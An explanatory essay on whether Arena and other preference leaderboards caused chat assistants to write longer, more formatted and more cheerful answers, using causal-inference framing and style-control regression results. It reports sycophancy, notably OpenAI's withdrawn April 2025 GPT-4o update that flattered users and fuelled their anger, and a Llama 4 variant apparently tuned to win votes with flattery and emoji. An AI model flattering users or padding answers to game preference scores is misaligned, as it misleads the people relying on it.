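# Did preference leaderboards cause chat assistants to write longer, more formatted and more enthusiastic answers?

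## Arena votes, preference tuning and the change in how assistants write

A preference leaderboard ranks AI systems by which of their answers people prefer. The best known is Arena, a public website where a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed chat assistants and votes for the better one. LMSYS, a research collective with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in early 2026. By then, the company counted more than 5 million monthly users. AI developers cite Arena's rankings when they release new models.

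Between 2023 and 2025, many chat assistants began to write longer answers with more headings and bullet points and a more enthusiastic tone, often with emoji. Critics blamed the leaderboard, arguing that voters like this style and that developers supplied it to get a high rank. This causal claim is hard to test because, over the same years, developers were also training on human preferences for reasons unrelated to the leaderboard, models were becoming more capable, and people were asking them different questions.

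### From a vote to a score

Each comparison on Arena is called a battle. A visitor types any prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side without names. A visitor who cannot decide yet can keep chatting with both. The visitor then votes for one answer, the other, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, and votes cast after that point do not count. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site founders' paper on their method, reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. The average answer was 269 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most votes rested on a single exchange.

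Voters don't give reasons for their choices. They might prefer an answer because it was correct, because it was easier to scan, or because the other model refused to help.

Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a regression that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If $\xi_m$ is the strength of model $m$, the probability that it beats model $m'$ is

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'})}}$$

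The predicted chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss.

If model A wins 57 of 100 battles against model B, its odds of winning are 57 to 43, and the gap in strength that matches those odds is $\ln(57/43) \approx 0.28$. Arena publishes strengths on the chess rating scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so 0.28 becomes 49 points. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update to the rankings, showed the same gap between the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, at 1201, and the June version, at 1152. Gaps in strength add up, so if B beats a third model C by the same margin, the formula predicts that A will beat C in about 64% of battles, even if the two have never met.

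In the same update, LMSYS explained why it had dropped Elo, the chess rating system it started with. Elo adjusts a rating after every game and counts recent games more heavily, which suits players who improve. A model with fixed weights does not improve, so the order of its battles should not matter. But companies can change the models they host without notice, so LMSYS began to rank dated versions separately.

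The formula has one term per model and none for the length, layout or tone of an answer. Anything that wins votes raises the score, whether or not it makes the answer more useful. (Since August 2024 the site has also offered rankings with such terms added, under the name style control.)

### Preference tuning

Developers also use comparisons like these to train models. After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. Preference tuning makes it more likely to give answers that people like, usually in three steps.

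1. Collect comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. A dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which Chiang and colleagues set beside their own, holds 338,704 conversations from only 143 people.
2. Fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x, y)$. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with scores in place of strengths: people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))})$. Here the number belongs to a single answer rather than to a whole assistant, and the reward model can score answers that no person has ever compared.
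3. Train against it. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, normally with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model.

Some methods merge the last two steps, and some replace the reward model with another language model acting as judge. LMArena said in October 2024 that either a reward model or a language model judge guides the training of most language models.

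A reward model learns whatever separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones in its data. If people usually picked the longer answer, the model may give longer answers higher scores just for their length, and the third step can then lengthen answers to questions nobody voted on. This can happen without a leaderboard. Anthropic released its comparisons in 2022, a year before Arena opened, so assistants might well have drifted toward the same style without Arena.

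### How votes could reach a model

Arena could have had an effect of its own only if its votes influenced what developers built. The most direct route is training data. Under a policy that LMSYS (2024) published in March of that year, a developer receives data from the battles its own model took part in, though the opponent may appear only as "anonymous". Anyone can use the public releases, such as the 140,000 conversations in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* from July 2025. A developer can fit a reward model to these votes just as it would to paid comparisons. Some evidence suggests that training on Arena data can help a model climb the ranking. The Decoder describes an experiment in which training on more of it improved a model's results on Arena-style comparisons, while its results on outside benchmarks fell slightly. This leaves open how much of the gain came from style.

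Votes can also affect style through a developer's choice of which model to release, even if no model is trained on them. Since March 2024, developers have been able to test unreleased models on the site under codenames, so a developer can enter several candidates and release the one voters like best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. If the candidates differ in style and voters care about style, this selection will move the released assistant toward the voters' taste.

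If the candidate models barely differ, the top scorer wins mostly by luck, so picking it inflates the score without changing the writing. Singh and colleagues were concerned mainly with inflated scores, so their findings on private testing only partly support the claim that leaderboards changed how assistants write. Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Votes can still determine which model that is, because the developer is free to release the voters' favourite.

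Developers who see a heavily formatted model at the top of the leaderboard may also copy it, by training on its answers or by telling their annotators to favour the same look. But developers were copying other models before the leaderboard existed. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) published the first ranking a week after Arena launched, and the winner was Vicuna, which LMSYS had trained on ChatGPT conversations shared by users. At most, then, Arena helped developers choose which model to copy. Copying is probably the hardest route to detect, because it can change the models of a developer that never cared about its rank.

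LMArena wrote in 2025 that users' preferences "have already changed how models are trained, which ones get released", and that developers who test on the site learn, among other things, "what tone feels more human". It called such optimisation a positive thing. The company also sells evaluations to developers, which gives it a reason to overstate how much its votes matter. Its critics also think the votes shape the models, but they disagree with the company about whether the result is better.

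### Style drift

Style drift is the change in the length, formatting and tone of an assistant's answers across successive versions. Length and formatting are easy to count. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) counted tokens, as well as the headers, bold passages and lists that assistants produce with Markdown, a set of plain-text marks for layout. Tone takes more judgement to measure. Arena's *Sentiment Control* counted emoji and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort each conversation into one of five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic, encouraging and cheerful).

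An invented example shows all of these at once. To someone who wants to know whether cooked rice can go in the freezer, a terse assistant might reply:

> Yes. Cool it quickly, seal it in a bag and freeze it for up to a month.

And a padded one:

> Great question! 🍚 Freezing cooked rice is a fantastic way to save time and cut waste.
>
> **Short answer**
>
> - **Yes**, you can absolutely freeze it!
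>
> **How to do it**
>
> - **Cool** the rice quickly.
> - **Seal** it in a bag.
> - **Freeze** it for up to a month.
>
> Happy cooking! 🎉

Both answers give the same advice, but the second uses 45 words to the first's 17 and adds a compliment, two emoji and a lot of bold type. Someone following the steps at the kitchen counter might still prefer it.

Assistants' writing did not always change in the same direction. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in March 2025, its list of changes included "Fewer emojis" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and the updated model still reached second place on Arena. Arena remarked that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than their predecessors, but this was an impression, not a measured trend.

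### The accusation and the rival view

An early version of the complaint appeared in April 2024, when Durner (2024), in *Chatbot Arena Trickery*, repeated Peter Gostev's LinkedIn remark that Google had "hacked" the leaderboard by having Gemini 1.5 format its answers nicely. Durner agreed and called the site a popularity contest.

Criticism of Chatbot Arena grew sharply in April 2025. Meta had won a high rank with a version of Llama 4 that it did not release to the public, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared the same month. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) argued that developers who can test dozens of variants have a strong incentive to game the ranking, and that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well there. According to The Decoder, Andrej Karpathy, a former Tesla and OpenAI engineer, had grown suspicious of the rankings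 because a Gemini model that was far ahead of the field on Arena disappointed him in use, while Claude 3.5, one of the best models for his everyday work, ranked much lower.

In Karpathy's best-known remark, which Surge AI quotes, Karpathy wrote that teams had given different amounts of attention to Arena scores and were getting better Arena models rather than better models overall. Karpathy was guessing at what an Arena-optimised model looks like: "Possibly something with a lot of nested lists, bullet points and emoji." If the guess is right, the style should be most marked at the developers that cared most about their rank, which can be tested.

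Goedecke argued in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* that anyone could see GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5, but most voters can't tell which of two answers from models above that level has the better content. Style therefore decides the vote, and, according to Goedecke, AI companies know this.

Surge AI makes the harshest version of this charge, writing that researchers spent months "tuning emoji frequency" because their managers demanded a higher score. If true, that would be close to direct evidence. But Surge doesn't name the researchers, and it published the charge to launch a rival leaderboard. In an earlier attack on Arena, Surge said its staff had reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That figure may mean that Arena's voters are careless, but it doesn't measure how often length or formatting swayed them.

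The rival view is that longer answers are often better answers. LMSYS raised this possibility in the post that introduced style control, noting that length may go together with substance and that a statistical adjustment cannot fully separate the two. In the post's example, an assistant that works through a reasoning question step by step writes more and is also more likely to get it right, so a voter who picks the longer answer may be picking the correct one. Arena expressed the same reservation about a positive tone. If this view is right, a developer with no interest in leaderboards would also have lengthened its answers, because longer answers served its customers better.

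Goedecke accepts part of this, since longer answers do contain more facts, but thinks the setting misleads voters. Padding may win over someone who is only comparing two answers, but it would hinder someone trying to fix a program. The two sides disagree about how much of the added text helps a reader who needs to use the answer, which vote counts cannot measure.

### Dates

- 24 April 2023: voting begins on Chatbot Arena. Zheng and colleagues publish the first ranking, of nine models, on 3 May.
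- December 2023: the site replaces Elo ratings with the Bradley–Terry model.
- March 2024: Arena begins to test unreleased models for developers.
- 28 August 2024: LMSYS introduces style control.
- September 2024: Chatbot Arena leaves the LMSYS website for one of its own.
- April 2025: Chen, Chiang and colleagues' *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) introduces sentiment control, which adds emoji and tone to the adjustment.
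- May 2025: the site relaunches with a new design as LMArena, and LMArena announces $100 million in seed funding.

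## What it means to say a leaderboard caused the change

A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Rubin (2008), in *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis*, builds this comparison from three parts. A unit is a particular thing at a particular time, such as a patient today. A treatment is an action that someone could take or withhold. The potential outcomes are the two values a later measurement would have with and without the treatment. The effect on that unit is a comparison of the two values, such as their difference. The outcome that did not happen is the counterfactual.

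For Arena, the unit can be one developer's assistant at a given date, and the measurement can be its style, $S$, such as the average number of words, bullet points or emoji in its replies to a fixed list of prompts. The treatment is harder to define. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, warn that an effect has no definite meaning if the treatment comes in versions that work differently, as a heart transplant does when surgeons differ in skill. "No leaderboard" also has several versions: LMSYS might never have opened the site, might have published votes without a ranking, or might have ranked models with style control from the first day. Developers would probably have responded differently to each. Most critics seem to mean a world in which the site never opened.

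### Four claims that critics run together

Critics often take only a few sentences to move from what voters like to what developers did. Goedecke, for example, goes from voters' taste for chatty answers with emoji to the Arena version of Llama 4, which Meta seems to have tuned to write very long answers full of emoji. Arguments like this combine at least four claims, and each claim needs its own counterfactual.

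One is that voters reward style. The unit is then a single battle, not an assistant. Take one voter, one prompt and one opposing answer, and let $V$ be 1 if the voter picks the answer under study and 0 otherwise. The counterfactual is an answer with the same content but without the formatting, padding or cheer:

$$V(\text{styled}) - V(\text{plain})$$

If this difference is above zero on average, voters reward style. We can't yet conclude anything about how any assistant writes, because developers could ignore the votes.

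Another claim is that preference tuning of any kind produces the style. Here the counterfactual is the same starting model, trained on example answers but not on any comparisons:

$$S(\text{tuned on preferences}) - S(\text{examples only})$$

This covers paid annotators and a developer's own users as much as Arena, so evidence for it does not by itself implicate the leaderboard.

Training on Arena data might have an effect beyond that of preference tuning in general. To isolate it, the comparison has to be with the same model tuned on an equal quantity of comparisons from somewhere else:

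$$S(\text{Arena votes}) - S(\text{other comparisons})$$

The estimated effect of a leaderboard depends on the baseline. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model's answers average 200 words after training on examples only, 300 after tuning on paid annotators' choices and 320 after tuning on Arena votes. Someone who compares 320 with 200 will attribute all 120 extra words to Arena, but 100 of them come from preference tuning in general and only 20 from using Arena's votes.

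The remaining claim is about competition, namely that developers chose the style because they wanted a high rank:

$$S(\text{rank pursued}) - S(\text{rank not pursued})$$

In this counterfactual, the developer has the same staff, computers and customers but doesn't care where its model ranks. The claim can be true even of a developer that never trains on Arena votes, because rank can also guide what it releases. Training on Arena votes doesn't make the claim true either, since a developer with no interest in rank might use the public data only because it is free, and its model might pick up the style that way.

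Llama 4 is good evidence that at least one developer tried to raise its rank through style. Surge AI describes asking the Arena version what time it was and getting bold text, emoji and paragraphs of flattery. Meta released a different version to the public, so if $S$ measures the assistants people use, the Arena version contributed nothing to the drift.

### A causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Six parts are enough for this question: Arena incentives (the pull of a high rank), preference data, product decisions, capability, prompts and style. A plausible set of arrows is:

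- From Arena incentives to preference data, meaning the votes or annotators' choices that a developer trains on.
- From Arena incentives to product decisions, such as which candidate to release.
- From preference data and product decisions to style.
- From capability to style, because a model that can work through a hard problem has more to write, and from capability to Arena incentives, because a developer near the top has more to gain from the ranking.
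- From prompts to style, because a request for a travel plan invites a longer answer than a request for a date. Prompts also affect preference data, since votes depend on what people ask, and Arena incentives, since a developer whose customers mostly chat has more reason to care about a chat leaderboard.

Capability and prompts are confounders in this graph because they affect both style and whether a developer pursues rank. An invented example shows how much a confounder can distort a comparison. Ten developers have strong models and ten have weak ones. Eight of the developers with strong models pursue rank, but only two of those with weak models do. Among developers with strong models, the pursuers' answers average 400 words and the others' 380. Among those with weak models, the averages are 250 and 230. In both groups, pursuers' answers are 20 words longer on average. When the groups are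 combined, pursuers' answers average 370 words and the others' 260, a gap of 110 words, most of which is due to capability.

The standard remedy is to compare developers within each level of capability and then average over the levels:

$$E[S \mid do(r)] = \sum_c E[S \mid r, c]\,P(c)$$

Here $r$ is whether a developer pursues rank, $c$ is capability, and $do(r)$ means that someone sets $r$ from outside instead of observing it. In the example, the formula gives 325 words with pursuit and 305 without, so the gap shrinks to 20 words. The formula works only if capability is the sole confounder; otherwise $c$ must also include prompts and any other confounders.

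Leaving out a confounder can make an effect look larger or smaller than it is. Hernán and Robins give a rule of thumb: if the confounder raises both the treatment and the outcome, the unadjusted estimate is too high, and if it raises one and lowers the other, the estimate is too low. Ignoring capability would therefore overstate Arena's effect if leading developers try hardest to raise their rank, and understate it if struggling developers try hardest, to get noticed.

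Preference data and product decisions are mediators, because the pursuit of rank affects style through them. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, a path through a mediator is part of how a cause has its effect, so it belongs in the total effect. Suppose pursuing rank adds 60 words to a typical answer, 40 through preference data and 20 through decisions about what to release. An analyst who compares only developers with the same kind of preference data will, at best, find the 20 words added through release decisions.

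Even that figure could be wrong. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) shows that comparing cases with the same value of a mediator can create an association where there is no effect. Two developers might have preference data that favour lists equally. The first wants a high rank. The second doesn't, but its data favour lists because its designers love them. Those designers also put lists in the example answers, which the first developer's staff never did. The second developer's assistant may then use more lists, and pursuing rank will seem to make answers plainer.

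Pearl's "back-door" criterion is a rule for choosing which variables to adjust for. The cause must not affect any of them, and together they must block every path between cause and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the cause. Correlations alone are not enough to apply the rule, because mediators and confounders can both correlate with the pursuit of rank and with style. The analyst also has to know, or assume, which variables affect which.

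Whether a factor is a confounder or a mediator often depends on timing. A company's early decision to sell a chat app to consumers is a confounder, because it gives the company reason both to want a high rank and to adopt a friendly tone. Its later decision to release the candidate with the best Arena score is a mediator. Capability can also be either. Surge AI writes that researchers under pressure to raise their score stop making the model smarter. If so, pursuing rank lowers capability, and matching finished models on capability adjusts for something the pursuit has already changed. It is safer to match on capability measured before the developer began to pursue rank.

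### The accusation as an argument

With these distinctions, the accusation becomes an argument with five premises.

1. Between 2023 and 2025, chat assistants came to give longer, more formatted and more enthusiastic answers to the same prompts. Tests of frozen models from different dates bear on this.
2. Arena voters prefer such answers even when the content is no better. The evidence comes from style coefficients and from experiments that restyle an answer without changing its content.
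3. Tuning on such preferences, or choosing releases by them, makes assistants write that way. Studies of reward models and comparisons of models before and after preference tuning bear on this.
4. Developers trained on Arena votes or pursued a high rank, and this affected the assistants they released. Relevant evidence includes the unequal access to Arena data that Singh and colleagues documented, private testing, and what developers did when style-controlled rankings appeared.
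5. Without Arena, other causes (developers' own preference data, capability gains, new kinds of prompts) would not have made up the difference. Comparisons between developers with more and less exposure bear on this, as do comparisons between models of equal capability.
6. So the drift would have been smaller without the leaderboard.

Critics focus mostly on voters' tastes and developers' motives. But everything up to premise 4 could be true and the conclusion still false if developers would have arrived at the same style by tuning on their own users' ratings. The conclusion, that the drift would have been smaller without Arena, is also weaker than what some critics claim. It could be true without Arena being the main cause, or even a large one.

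Courts face a similar question when they ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's action. Pearl calls the answer the probability of necessity. Applied here, it is the chance that a rank-seeker's model which grew much wordier would not have done so if its developer had ignored rank. Let $p_1$ be the share of rank-seekers' models that grew much wordier, and $p_0$ the share among comparable models from other developers. If nothing confounds the comparison, and pursuing rank never holds a model's length down, the probability is

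$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

With 80% and 60%, the formula gives 25%. Most rank-seekers' models grew wordier, but three-quarters of those would have done so anyway. The formula assumes that rank-seeking never makes models terser, which is doubtful after August 2024 because a developer chasing the style-controlled ranking had less to gain from length. If the assumption is false, the formula gives only a lower bound.

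### Obstacles to a test

The fundamental problem of causal inference, as Rubin describes it, is that nobody can observe the same unit both with and without the treatment. Medical researchers get around this by comparing many patients, some of whom receive the treatment. But Arena's ranking became visible to every developer at once, so if the unit is the whole industry, there is one treated case and no untreated one. Researchers can look at what changed when the site changed its rankings, or compare developers with different exposure to them, but then they have to assume that the earlier period or the less exposed developers resemble the world without Arena.

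Developers also affect one another. Hernán and Robins call this interference, and illustrate it with two transplant patients, Zeus and Hera: if Hera's new heart upsets Zeus so much that he dies after his own operation, then his outcome depends on her treatment as well as his. Likewise, a developer's style depends on its rivals. Write $S_i(a, b)$ for the style of developer $i$'s assistant, where $a$ is 1 if that developer pursues rank and $b$ is 1 if its rivals do. A comparison between developers can at best recover

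$$S_i(1,1) - S_i(0,1)$$

which is the effect of joining a race that is already on. The accusation is about the race as a whole, so for a rank-seeker the relevant difference is $S_i(1,1) - S_i(0,0)$.

A leaderboard's effect on answer length can be very different from the gap between developers that compete on it and those that don't. Suppose every assistant would average 200 words per answer without Arena. With Arena, assistants from developers that compete for rank average 250 words, and those from developers that don't compete but copy the winners average 230. The gap between the groups is 20 words, although Arena added 50 to one and 30 to the other. Difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time, would also give 20. Spillover can also widen the gap, for example when a developer that doesn't compete sells its assistant as the terse alternative to cheerful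 rivals.

Another obstacle is that the public sees only the models that developers choose to release. If a developer releases the wordiest of a dozen candidates because voters liked it, an outsider could easily conclude that the developer had changed its training, even if the candidates were no wordier on average than last year's. The amount of selection also varies between developers. LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer may submit as many public and private variants as it likes, capacity permitting, and that larger labs submit more because they develop more.

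Selection can also bias the comparison. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the example of two diseases that are independent in the general population, either of which is enough to put someone in hospital. Among hospital patients, having one disease makes the other less likely. Selection onto a leaderboard may have a similar effect. Suppose a model gets listed either because its developer wants a high rank or because it is already popular. Suppose also that chatty models become popular more easily. Listed models whose developers don't care about rank will then be unusually chatty, so a comparison among listed models will understate how much pursuing rank increases chattiness.

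Randomisation wouldn't solve this because, as Hernán and Robins point out, it protects against confounding but not against selection that happens afterwards. Testing every frozen model that a developer has released, whether or not it appears on Arena, would help. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had silently retired many models, so those still on the site are a poor sample of past models.

### Two hard cases

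A developer could ignore Arena and still tune on its own users' ratings. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what such tuning can do. The update made the assistant flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it.

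If a developer ignores Arena entirely, Arena caused none of the drift in its assistant, even though the assistant's eagerness to please may look exactly like something built for Arena voters. Without the site, the same users would give the same ratings, which would produce the same assistant. The drift supports the more general claim that preference tuning caused the change.

Arena's role at OpenAI is less clear. OpenAI's longer account doesn't mention Arena, but Surge AI, citing the Wall Street Journal, names the company's pursuit of Arena dominance as a major driver of the sycophancy. Both accounts could be right. If OpenAI leaned on user ratings partly to climb the ranking, the ratings were a mediator and some of their effect should be attributed to Arena. That depends on whether OpenAI would have added the thumbs-up signal if nobody there had cared about rank. Citing the Journal's reporting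 on a memo from late 2025, Tangermann writes in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that OpenAI's chief executive wanted the company "at the top of things like" Arena and also wanted it to make better use of signals from its own users. The memo came too late to explain the drift of 2023 and 2024, but it shows how closely the two aims can be linked.

A developer might never look at Arena but train on answers from a model that a rival tuned for Arena. Training on other models' answers is ordinary practice. OpenAI, for example, starts its tuning with ideal responses written by people "or existing models", though it does not specify whose. If a developer ignores Arena, none of its drift comes from its own pursuit of rank, but the leaderboard still caused part of that drift if $S_i(0,1) - S_i(0,0)$ is above zero.

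Arena can make a chat assistant wordier even if its developer has no interest in rank, because the developer may imitate a rival's model. For this to happen, the rival's model must be wordier because of Arena, not just because its developer tuned it on preferences. It must also be true that without Arena, the imitator would not have copied another model that was just as wordy. If both conditions hold, an analyst who sorts developers by their own interest in rank will put the imitator in the unexposed group, where its long answers will make Arena's effect look smaller than it is.

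## Whether voters reward length, formatting and tone

Arena voters tend to pick the longer of two answers, even after a statistical adjustment for which models wrote them. It is much less certain that they would still pick it if the extra words added nothing, because nearly all the evidence comes from votes on answers that differed in content as well as style.

### The style-control regression

In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of A's odds of beating B is the difference between their strengths, $\xi_A - \xi_B$. In August 2024, LMSYS added four style terms to the model, for length in tokens and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages.

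$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_{\text{length}}\, z_{\text{length}} + \gamma_{\text{lists}}\, z_{\text{lists}} + \gamma_{\text{headers}}\, z_{\text{headers}} + \gamma_{\text{bold}}\, z_{\text{bold}}$$

Each $z$ measures how much the two answers in a battle differ on one feature. Each $\gamma$ is a style coefficient, the weight of that difference in the vote. The fitting procedure now estimates these coefficients along with the strengths.

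To get $z$, LMSYS starts from the counts for the two answers, $f_A$ and $f_B$, and computes

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1020, or about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60, or about 0.33. An answer twice as long as the other always gets 0.33. LMSYS then divides each difference by its standard deviation across battles, so a coefficient measures the effect of a typical difference between two answers rather than of one extra token or bullet point.

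The strength terms address the simplest objection, that better models happen to write more. If a model always writes long answers and usually wins, its wins raise its strength without changing the length coefficient. The length coefficient depends on whether models win more than usual in battles where they write more than usual.

With all four features in the regression, the coefficients convert as follows (the win rate is for two equally strong models):

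| Feature | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Win rate | Rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 1.28 | 56.2% | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 1.03 | 50.8% | 5 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 1.02 | 50.6% | 4 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 1.02 | 50.5% | 3 |

For length, the odds are $e^{0.249} \approx 1.28$, the win rate is $1.28/2.28 \approx 56\%$, and the rating gap is $400 \times 0.249/\ln 10 \approx 43$ points. This gap is nearly as large as the 49-point gap between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4.

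Formatting seems almost irrelevant compared with length when a regression includes both. When LMSYS left length out, however, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold from 0.019 to 0.056. Longer answers usually contain more Markdown, so a regression that includes only one of these features can credit it with some of the other's effect.

The adjustment moved some models many places. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The April 2024 preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose family had drawn the early complaint about nicely formatted answers, fell from 11th to 18th. It fell to 21st when LMSYS adjusted for Markdown alone. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first under every adjustment.

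### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, Chen and colleagues added emoji and tone to the same regression. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.0285 and a positive one 0.0146, against −0.0258 for neutral and −0.0428 for negative. Voters therefore favoured positive answers over neutral or negative ones, but length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.2381. Very negative answers had a coefficient close to zero. Chen and colleagues suspect that these often responded to users who had asked to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me".

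The emoji coefficient was −0.0039, which is less than one rating point. This is evidence against the common belief, which Karpathy shared, that emoji help a model on Arena. The result has no reported margin of error, so it is safer to read it as no visible benefit than as a penalty. Emoji and enthusiasm also tend to appear together, so the coefficient for a very positive tone may include some of voters' liking for emoji.

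Chen and colleagues also published raw win rates, in which very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. These figures are more dramatic, but they are less informative because they don't adjust for model strength or answer length.

An average preference near zero can also come from strong tastes that cancel out. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) fitted a model with tastes that vary between users to 115,396 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. The average user slightly prefers an answer with emoji, which would win 52 or 53% of the time against an otherwise identical answer without them, but an estimated 46% of users dislike emoji. Tables divide users similarly, with 42% preferring an answer without one. Users agree more about length, with only 9% preferring shorter answers. An earlier analysis of Arena votes, *Estimating Consumer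 Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), also found that users' tastes differ mainly over style.

A developer could please many of its own users with emoji and still gain almost nothing on a leaderboard that averages over everyone. The same may be true of flattery. Liu (2026) scored about 98,000 Arena battles for flattery and other features, and found no detectable association between flattery and winning.

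### The same question on other sites

The French government runs Compar:IA, an arena for conversations in French. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 of its votes across 116 models, leaving out ties and measuring only the text visible when the user voted. They tested each of five formatting features alone, then all five together, then all five alongside length and measures of language such as readability and variety of vocabulary. The figures below are changes in the odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation difference in a feature, after accounting for which models were competing.

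| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The estimates for bold, headers and lists shrink at each step, and by the last column the estimate for lists is no longer distinguishable from zero. When a feature is tested alone, its estimate includes the effect of whatever usually comes with it, so testing only bullet points will overstate how much voters like them.

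In the fullest version of Zilinskas and colleagues' analysis, length raised an answer's odds of winning by 8.3%, well below the 28% in LMSYS's regression, while bold text had a larger effect than in LMSYS's. The figures are not directly comparable, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference between two answers instead of the relative one, and some of their language measures overlap with length. Both analyses find that voters favour long, formatted answers, but they differ on how much of that preference is due to length and how much to formatting.

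Zilinskas and colleagues also found that length has diminishing returns. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. Bold type was associated with 30.1% higher odds after a single exchange and 7.4% after more than one. Users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways. Still, if bold type matters most at first sight, Arena's voting conditions favour it, since most votes there follow a single exchange.

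The pattern also appears among people who are using a chat application rather than visiting a website to judge models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from votes in the data-labelling company's own chat application. Scale occasionally asks users, mid-conversation, to choose between their current model's reply and a rival's. A reply 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favoured longer and more formatted answers in Scale's style-controlled regression, which accounts for the models' strengths. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th.

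Scale's results suggest that the preference for longer answers is not unique to Arena's visitors. A developer that polled its own users would probably have found a similar preference.

### What a style coefficient mixes together

These regressions adjust for the average strength of each model, but not for how good each answer was. Suppose the log-odds of a vote depend on a length gap $\ell$ and a gap in completeness $c$:

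$$\xi_A - \xi_B + \tau \ell + \kappa c$$

Here $\tau$ is the taste for length itself, which is what critics have in mind, and $\kappa$ is the taste for completeness. Longer answers tend to be more complete, so write $c = \lambda \ell$ plus a remainder unrelated to length. An analyst who can measure length but not completeness will then estimate roughly

$$\gamma_{\text{length}} \approx \tau + \kappa\lambda$$

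LMSYS's coefficient of 0.249 could come entirely from a taste for length, or entirely from a taste for completeness, with $\tau$ at zero. Voters could also dislike padding, because a $\tau$ of −0.05 and a $\kappa\lambda$ of about 0.30 would give the same coefficient.

The strength terms can do little about this, because the quality of a model's answers varies widely from prompt to prompt. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model grade the factual accuracy of every answer in their sample from 0 to 10. Differences between the models' averages explained only 9% of the variation in these grades, and the rest was between answers from the same model.

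Their study goes furthest towards separating accuracy from style, because its regression includes each answer's accuracy grade. With accuracy held fixed, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. An answer graded 10 beats one graded 7 only 57% of the time, though an answer graded 7 beats one graded 3 in 73% of cases. So voters don't prefer long answers merely because they contain fewer errors. But correct answers also vary in thoroughness, which the regression doesn't separate from length. The grades are also imperfect. A second model that re-graded a sample agreed about 81% of the time on whether an answer's grade was low, middling or high.

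Liu tried to get around the problem by looking at evenly matched models. Using only style, Liu could tell a random win from a random loss 65.6% of the time across all battles, and 58.5% of the time when the two models had similar win rates. Using only the models' identities, the figure for those close battles was 53%. Liu overstated the result by concluding that formatting decides the winner at the top of the leaderboard. The close battles were chosen because the models had similar records, so knowing which models were competing was bound to help little. Two models of equal average strength can also differ on a particular prompt, with one giving a good answer and the other a poor one.

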